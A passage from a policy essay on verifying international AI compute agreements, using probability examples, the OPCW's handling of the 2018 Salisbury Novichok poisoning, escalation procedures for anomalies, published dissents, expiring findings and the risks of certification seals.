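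Suspicion of leniency doesn't weaken an adverse finding. An assessor that always reports "clean" would never produce one, so the finding still raises the verifier's estimate from 20 per cent to 78. Kydd's model of biased mediators has a similar result. An accusation by an assessor from a hostile state is weaker evidence. If the verifier sees a 25 per cent chance that the assessor would accuse the prover whatever it found, the accusation raises the estimate from 20 per cent to only about 40.

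This is why an assessor's record matters. Suppose an honest assessor would issue a clean report 82 per cent of the time, and an assessor has issued ten reports on similar sites, all clean. The chance of an honest assessor doing so is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14 per cent. A reader who began with a 25 per cent suspicion that this assessor always issues clean reports should now have a suspicion of about 71 per cent. A single adverse finding would have removed it. In practice, a dishonest assessor can report trivial faults to earn trust, so an unwelcome finding is better evidence of honesty when it harms the interests of the assessor's client or home government. UNMOVIC made findings of this kind against both sides in Iraq.

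### When a second opinion adds little

Suppose a second assessor, equally good and fully trusted, also reports "clean". If the two assessors' errors are independent, both miss a violation with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both clear an honest operator with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance of a violation falls to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.722), or about 2 per cent.

Independence here means that one assessor's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. Assessors can fail this condition without any dishonesty:

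- **Shared methods.** Suppose their common method can never reveal a fifth of all violations and catches 87.5 per cent of the rest. Each assessor still catches 70 per cent overall. But two clean reports now leave a 6 per cent chance of a violation, and a third would leave it there.
- **Shared funders.** Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a funder has made its assessors report "clean". Two clean reports leave about 8 per cent if both depend on that funder, and 6 per cent if each has a separate funder under the same suspicion.
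- **Shared data.** If the prover edited the logs before handing them over, two teams can analyse them perfectly and both be wrong.

Different kinds of evidence help more than extra experts signing the same finding. Baker and colleagues count six "largely independent" layers of verification, ranging from chip features and power meters to staff testimony and intelligence work. If someone fakes a power reading, an engineer could still testify. The layers are not fully independent, though, because a government that controls both the building and its staff may be able to defeat several at once.

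### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Scientists at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Britain said the Soviet Union had developed. Nine days after the attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its own materials. The next day Britain said Russia was highly likely to be responsible.

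Chemists could identify the poison but could not determine who had ordered its use. Britain asked the OPCW to check the chemistry, and the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how it did so. After an advance visit, its team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. The team took blood from the Skripals and from Nicholas Bailey, the third person in hospital, and checked their identities against official photographs. It collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated, and documented who held each sample at every stage. It also took portions of the British samples to compare the results.

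The OPCW sent the samples to four of its designated laboratories, which qualify through blind tests. Two analysed the environmental samples and two the blood, according to Britain's account to the Council (Wilson, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*). All four found the nerve agent. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity.

The published summary doesn't name Novichok or identify Russia as the source. The chemical's name and structure are in a classified report that all member states could read. Wilson conceded that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory that made the poison. Britain's case against Russia rested on a separate argument that only Russia had the technical means, the experience and the motive. That argument relied partly on intelligence that other states couldn't check.

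On 4 April, before the results arrived, Russia's delegates said that Russia would recognise an investigation only if Russians took part (Kalamanov and Rybalchenko, 2018, *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov*). Russia proposed a joint inquiry that day, and the Council rejected it with 6 votes for, 15 against and 17 abstentions. China, Iran, Algeria, Azerbaijan and Sudan supported the proposal, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018). Britain called the vote a robust defeat for Russia, but Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, also claimed success. He added the abstentions to the votes in favour and said that more than half of the members had refused to side with the West, according to Daily Excelsior's *Russian bid for joint inquiry into England spy poisoning fails*.

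After the results from the Salisbury samples came out, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov suggested that a laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that it had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to test the laboratories' work, and that two of them had reported finding it. The chemical had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples, it said. The OPCW doesn't give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. This secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but it also meant that outsiders had to take part of the explanation on trust.

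On 18 April Russia said it would not take any conclusions at face value until its experts could see the victims, the OPCW's analytical data and all of Britain's information. Shulgin (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, 2018) correctly pointed out that the OPCW had not traced the chemical to Russia. Igor Rybalchenko, a Russian defence ministry chemist, had argued that any well-equipped modern laboratory could make such agents from published formulas. The laboratories could not settle how much the identity of the poison implicated Russia. A reader who agreed with Rybalchenko would learn little from it about the culprit, while one who thought Russia ten times as likely as any other attacker to use that poison would multiply the odds of Russian guilt by ten.

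### Persuading the accused and persuading onlookers

Most of the countries that acted against Russia did so before the OPCW reported. EU leaders unanimously backed Britain's assessment on 22 March, and four days later Germany, the United States and many others announced that they would expel Russian diplomats. In all, 28 countries expelled 153 diplomats, according to 5 Essex's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). Ireland's foreign minister told parliament in May that the OPCW's role, "while significant, was not decisive" in the Irish expulsion (Oireachtas, 2018). The expulsions are therefore evidence of Britain's credibility with its friends rather than of the OPCW's influence. The Council's vote also came too early to measure that influence.

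A guilty government already knows what it did, so a finding can only make its denials harder to sustain. An innocent government, or one that doesn't know what its own agencies or companies did, might learn something from the finding. In 2025 a British public inquiry called the evidence of a Russian state attack "overwhelming", according to DZRH's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*, though Russia has always denied involvement. The inquiry also used secret evidence, so sceptics abroad would have to trust a British judge about that evidence.

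The chemical finding did have a practical effect. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended considering changes to the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Russia objected to a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States to add Novichoks, but dropped its objection after other states accepted Russia's own proposed additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the amended list doesn't use the word "Novichok". So states that still disagreed about who was behind the attack could agree on which chemicals to control.

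An AI agreement should therefore not make the accused party's consent a condition for accepting a finding. Its inspections should produce evidence that undecided states can examine. The accused could still have a right to send an observer and receive a sealed copy of the evidence. Another copy could be held in reserve for an agreed laboratory to test if the accused announced a contrary result. Britain refused Russia's request for samples, according to The Wire's *India Opts to Be Neutral as UK and Russia Continue to Spar*. Sharing them might not have changed Russia's answer, but it would have removed one of Russia's complaints.

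### From an anomaly to an accusation

Many findings will be less clear than a nerve agent in a blood sample. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, because a cosmic ray changed one bit in memory, or because the checking software had an error. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains that the check doesn't deter anyone if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating.

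Routine screening makes this problem worse because violations are rare among the items it covers. Suppose only 1 per cent of batches of records are false, and the check again catches 70 per cent of false batches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A flagged batch has only a 12 per cent chance of being false. If a second, independent check also flags it, the chance rises to 66 per cent, and a third independent flag raises it to 97 per cent. A first flag therefore justifies asking questions, but an accusation should wait for more evidence.

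Baker and colleagues list responses that become progressively more severe:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle most cases quietly.
2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** Inspectors could check more records there and interview more staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts a facility's nuclear material.
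3. **Allow more intrusive checks.** A test might report more than a yes or no, or people might read material that normally only software sees.
4. **Pause the computers.** In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, at great economic cost.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** This would deter a prover from committing many small violations, each of which it could explain away.

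These steps work best if the parties agree in advance on deadlines and on who decides when to move to the next step. The chemical weapons treaty had a procedure for asking another state to clarify its conduct. Kelle recounts that Britain didn't use it over Salisbury and took the matter to the OPCW by another route. This let Russia complain about procedure, and Russia later sent Britain its own questions under the treaty's clarification article. An AI agreement could make a short clarification stage compulsory except in emergencies.

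In the system overview, the procedure is meant to end by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. Sometimes there will be too little evidence to do this, but the parties can still learn from the number of unresolved cases. Suppose trials of the equipment show that a site should average two innocent anomalies a month, occurring at random. The chance of ten or more in one month would be about one in 20,000. If that happened, the verifier could justify a wider investigation without proving that any single anomaly was deliberate. A fault in the equipment could also explain the excess, so the investigation should begin by replacing the equipment.

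Consistent wording would help too. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), from the British inquiry, defines "likely" as more likely than not and "sure" as beyond reasonable doubt, and it does not count "possible" as a finding. Similar definitions in AI reports would make it harder for a minister to present a likely explanation as a proven one.

### Publishing dissent

Experts on a panel may disagree about a measurement or what it means. Publishing a dissent gives the accused something to quote, but hiding it can do more damage if it leaks. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Two months later, someone leaked an internal engineering assessment that disputed how gas cylinders had reached the site, and Russia and Syria used it to attack the report. The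 OPCW rejected the criticism, but it had to defend its treatment of the dissent as well as its findings.

A panel could publish minority opinions with the majority's reply, after removing secrets. Each minority opinion should identify the step where the experts disagreed, so that others can test it. Publishing dissents would make unanimous reports more valuable, because readers would know that the panel would have published any disagreement. Readers would need to treat dissents by experts from the accused's or accuser's country with care, since their governments may have told them to object.

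### When a finding expires

If experts correctly established that October's records were complete, that finding stays true, but a finding that a data centre "runs only approved models" can become false as soon as the operator loads an unapproved one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

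Suppose a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 20 per cent to 7 per cent, and an operator keeping the rules has a 2 per cent chance each month of starting to break them. Without another check, the chance of a violation rises to about 27 per cent after a year, higher than before the inspection.

A finding needs both an end date and a list of events that end it sooner. The list could include a new model, new firmware, a replaced chip, a broken seal or a newly published attack on the device. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of software and extra reviews after major events. Assessors would never catch up if every small update cancelled the whole finding, so the parties could let minor changes trigger only a short test of the affected part. An expired finding should count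 as missing information and not as evidence of guilt.

### Whether a seal of approval can do harm

Some critics object that a third party's approval can leave people worse off than no approval, because it makes them less vigilant. This can happen when the check is weak. Suppose the verifier's own intelligence work would catch half of all violations, but only a quarter once the verifier cuts that work after experts approve the site. If the experts catch 70 per cent, the two together catch about 78 per cent. If the experts catch only 10 per cent, the total falls to about 33 per cent. In this example, using the experts helps only if they catch more than a third of violations.

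Seals with weak standards can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's standards were lax, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

A developer could obtain a misleading seal even from honest auditors by commissioning several audits and publishing only a favourable one. With the original figures, a violator that hires three independent auditors has about a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report. A reader who assumes the published report came from the only audit would put the chance of a violation at 7 per cent, when it is about 14 per cent. A public register that lists every audit before it starts would expose missing reports.

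The objection is a good reason to reject a bare "verified" label, but not to abandon outside checks, since people would then have only the prover's word or a rival's accusation. A useful certificate would state the exact claim, the parts nobody examined, the share of planted violations the assessors caught in blind trials, and the expiry date. Verifiers should also continue their own intelligence work until the experts have a measured record of catching violations.
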